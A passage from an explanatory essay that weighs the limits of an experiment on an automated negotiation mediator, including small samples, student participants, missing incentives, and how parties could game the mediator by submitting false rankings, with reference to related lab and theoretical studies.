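With only 13 pairs in each group, a few unusual pairs can change the result. One pair that scored 1,040 instead of 1,440 would lower its group's average by about 31 points. All the students studied computer science, so they were probably more comfortable than most people with score sheets and calculators. People with less practice might miss more trades and have more to gain from a mediator, or they might find its suggestions harder to judge. Every pair also negotiated the same dispute. Lin and colleagues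 planned further tests with more issues and with options whose values do not simply add up.

The participants didn't have to live with the noise or trash they were negotiating over, and Lin and colleagues don't mention any payment that depended on points. Salmon later offered her participants a small incentive: one ticket in a lottery for a $200 gift certificate, and another for every 50 points they scored above 500. People with a real grievance might reject a good trade because it came from a program or because it benefited a neighbour they disliked.

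The students also had no reason to deceive the mediator, and Lin and colleagues don't describe any opportunity to do so. In a real dispute, the parties would write their own rankings and could benefit from a false one. Suppose Alex pretends to want nothing done about parking. The mediator would treat calling the police as a concession by Alex, though it is actually the option both neighbours want most. Alex could offer this false concession in return for winning on noise, and would finish with 820 points to Tyler's 620. The joint score would still be 1,440, so the deal would look like a complete success in an experiment that used joint score to measure the mediator's performance.

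*A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* describes a laboratory simulation in which participants used this tactic in 28% of their negotiations. They misrepresented their position on a shared interest and got favourable outcomes by doing so. Some lied outright, while others kept quiet when the other side offered what they wanted. Participants were less likely to do this when both sides realised they had a common interest. A mediator that pointed out the common interest early could therefore discourage the tactic, but AniMed* can find that interest only if both sides give honest rankings.

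Theorists disagree about how much lying damages mediation. Fey and Ramsay (2010) analyse a mediator who carries information between two parties and relies on what they disclose. In their model, the incentive to lie cancels the mediator's advantage, so the parties can reach any equilibrium outcome of mediation by talking directly to each other. *Mediating conflict in the lab*, by Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, starts from the opposite theoretical result, that a mediator can improve the chances of peace even without resources, enforcement power or better information than the parties.

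AniMed* can still be useful even if Fey and Ramsay's argument is right. An equilibrium assumes that people make the best use of what they know, but the unmediated students fell 200 points short of a deal they could have found by talking. A mediator can help such people by searching for deals for them. But that help depends on the rankings, and the 2011 experiment doesn't show how much a mediator would help if people could profit from falsifying them.

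Casella and colleagues designed an experiment that addresses this problem more directly. Two people negotiate over how to share a resource, and each has a private strength that determines their payoff if they fail to agree. They send messages about their strength to each other in one condition and to a mediator in another, so the researchers can compare what people disclose in each. In a similar test of AniMed*, Alex and Tyler would submit their own rankings, and researchers would then check those rankings against the score sheets.
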